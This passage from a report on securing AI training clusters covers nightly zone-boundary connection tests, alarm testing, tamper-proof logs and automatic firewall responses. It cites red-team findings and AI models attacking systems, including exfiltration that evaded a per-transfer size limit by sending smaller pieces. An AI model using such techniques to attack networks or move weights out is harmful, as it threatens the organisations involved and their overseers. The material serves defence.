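An earlier intruder can also leave a gap. The tool on the critical infrastructure organisation's web server was probably left over from a programme that invited outsiders to look for flaws. RAND observed one AI model use the progress that a different model had made on the same target, which saved time and money. A company that removes an attacker from one machine without checking the others may make the next attack easier.

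### Testing and detection

A company can find most of these gaps by trying to connect across its own zone boundaries. The example company has ten zones, which make 10 × 9 = 90 ordered pairs. A test program in each zone could try all 65,536 ports on one machine in every other zone, for a total of about 5.9 million attempts. At 1,000 attempts a second, the test would take 98 minutes, so the company could run it every night and compare the successful connections with its flow table. A new gap would stay open for a day at most, compared with six months on average under a yearly audit. Because the test covers only one machine per zone, the company should choose a different one each night.

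Such a test finds open connections but not dangerous uses of permitted ones, such as a login that works in too many places. People or AI models have to look for those. In a two-week project described in July 2026, AISI had several leading models search a test copy of its own research platform for configuration mistakes. They found several real problems, including one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users, and AISI fixed them. A network's owner can therefore use the same AI abilities that worry AISI in an attacker, and can use them first and with full knowledge of the design.

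Alarms need testing too. Someone had disabled the critical infrastructure organisation's alert for new administrator accounts, and nobody noticed when the red team created one. The alert worked when the organisation turned it back on and the team tried again. The organisation also appears to have blocked the team's first attempt to send out a gigabyte of mock data, but not a second attempt in smaller pieces. A limit on the size of each transfer doesn't protect weights unless the company also limits the total amount sent out.

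CISA advises organisations to record normal traffic patterns and investigate anything else, instead of searching only for signs of known attacks. The federal agency's defenders wrote a rule to recognise one of the team's tools and missed the other six kinds. CISA's advice should suit a training cluster better than an office, because cluster machines contact only a few destinations, in regular patterns. A cluster machine that tries to reach the laptops is suspicious whatever software it runs.

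Defenders also need records that an intruder can't read or change. Investigators at the federal agency captured network traffic on machines the team controlled, so the team could watch the investigation. The agency kept some logs for only 60 to 90 days, so after five months the records of the break-in could already have been gone.

AI attackers leave defenders less time to respond. In *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, Constantin (2026) reports that the NCSC wants organisations to reassess their resilience now. At the critical infrastructure organisation, the defenders took the affected website offline, then took another week to declare an incident. In that week, an attacker as fast as GPT-6.2 Astra could have finished more than 30 five-hour attacks.

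Some responses therefore have to be automatic. If a machine in the example company's cluster tries a forbidden connection, the firewall could immediately cut off that machine's access to the weight store and alert someone. If the alarm was false, the job could keep computing while a person checked the machine, and it would lose work only if it crashed before saving the next checkpoint.
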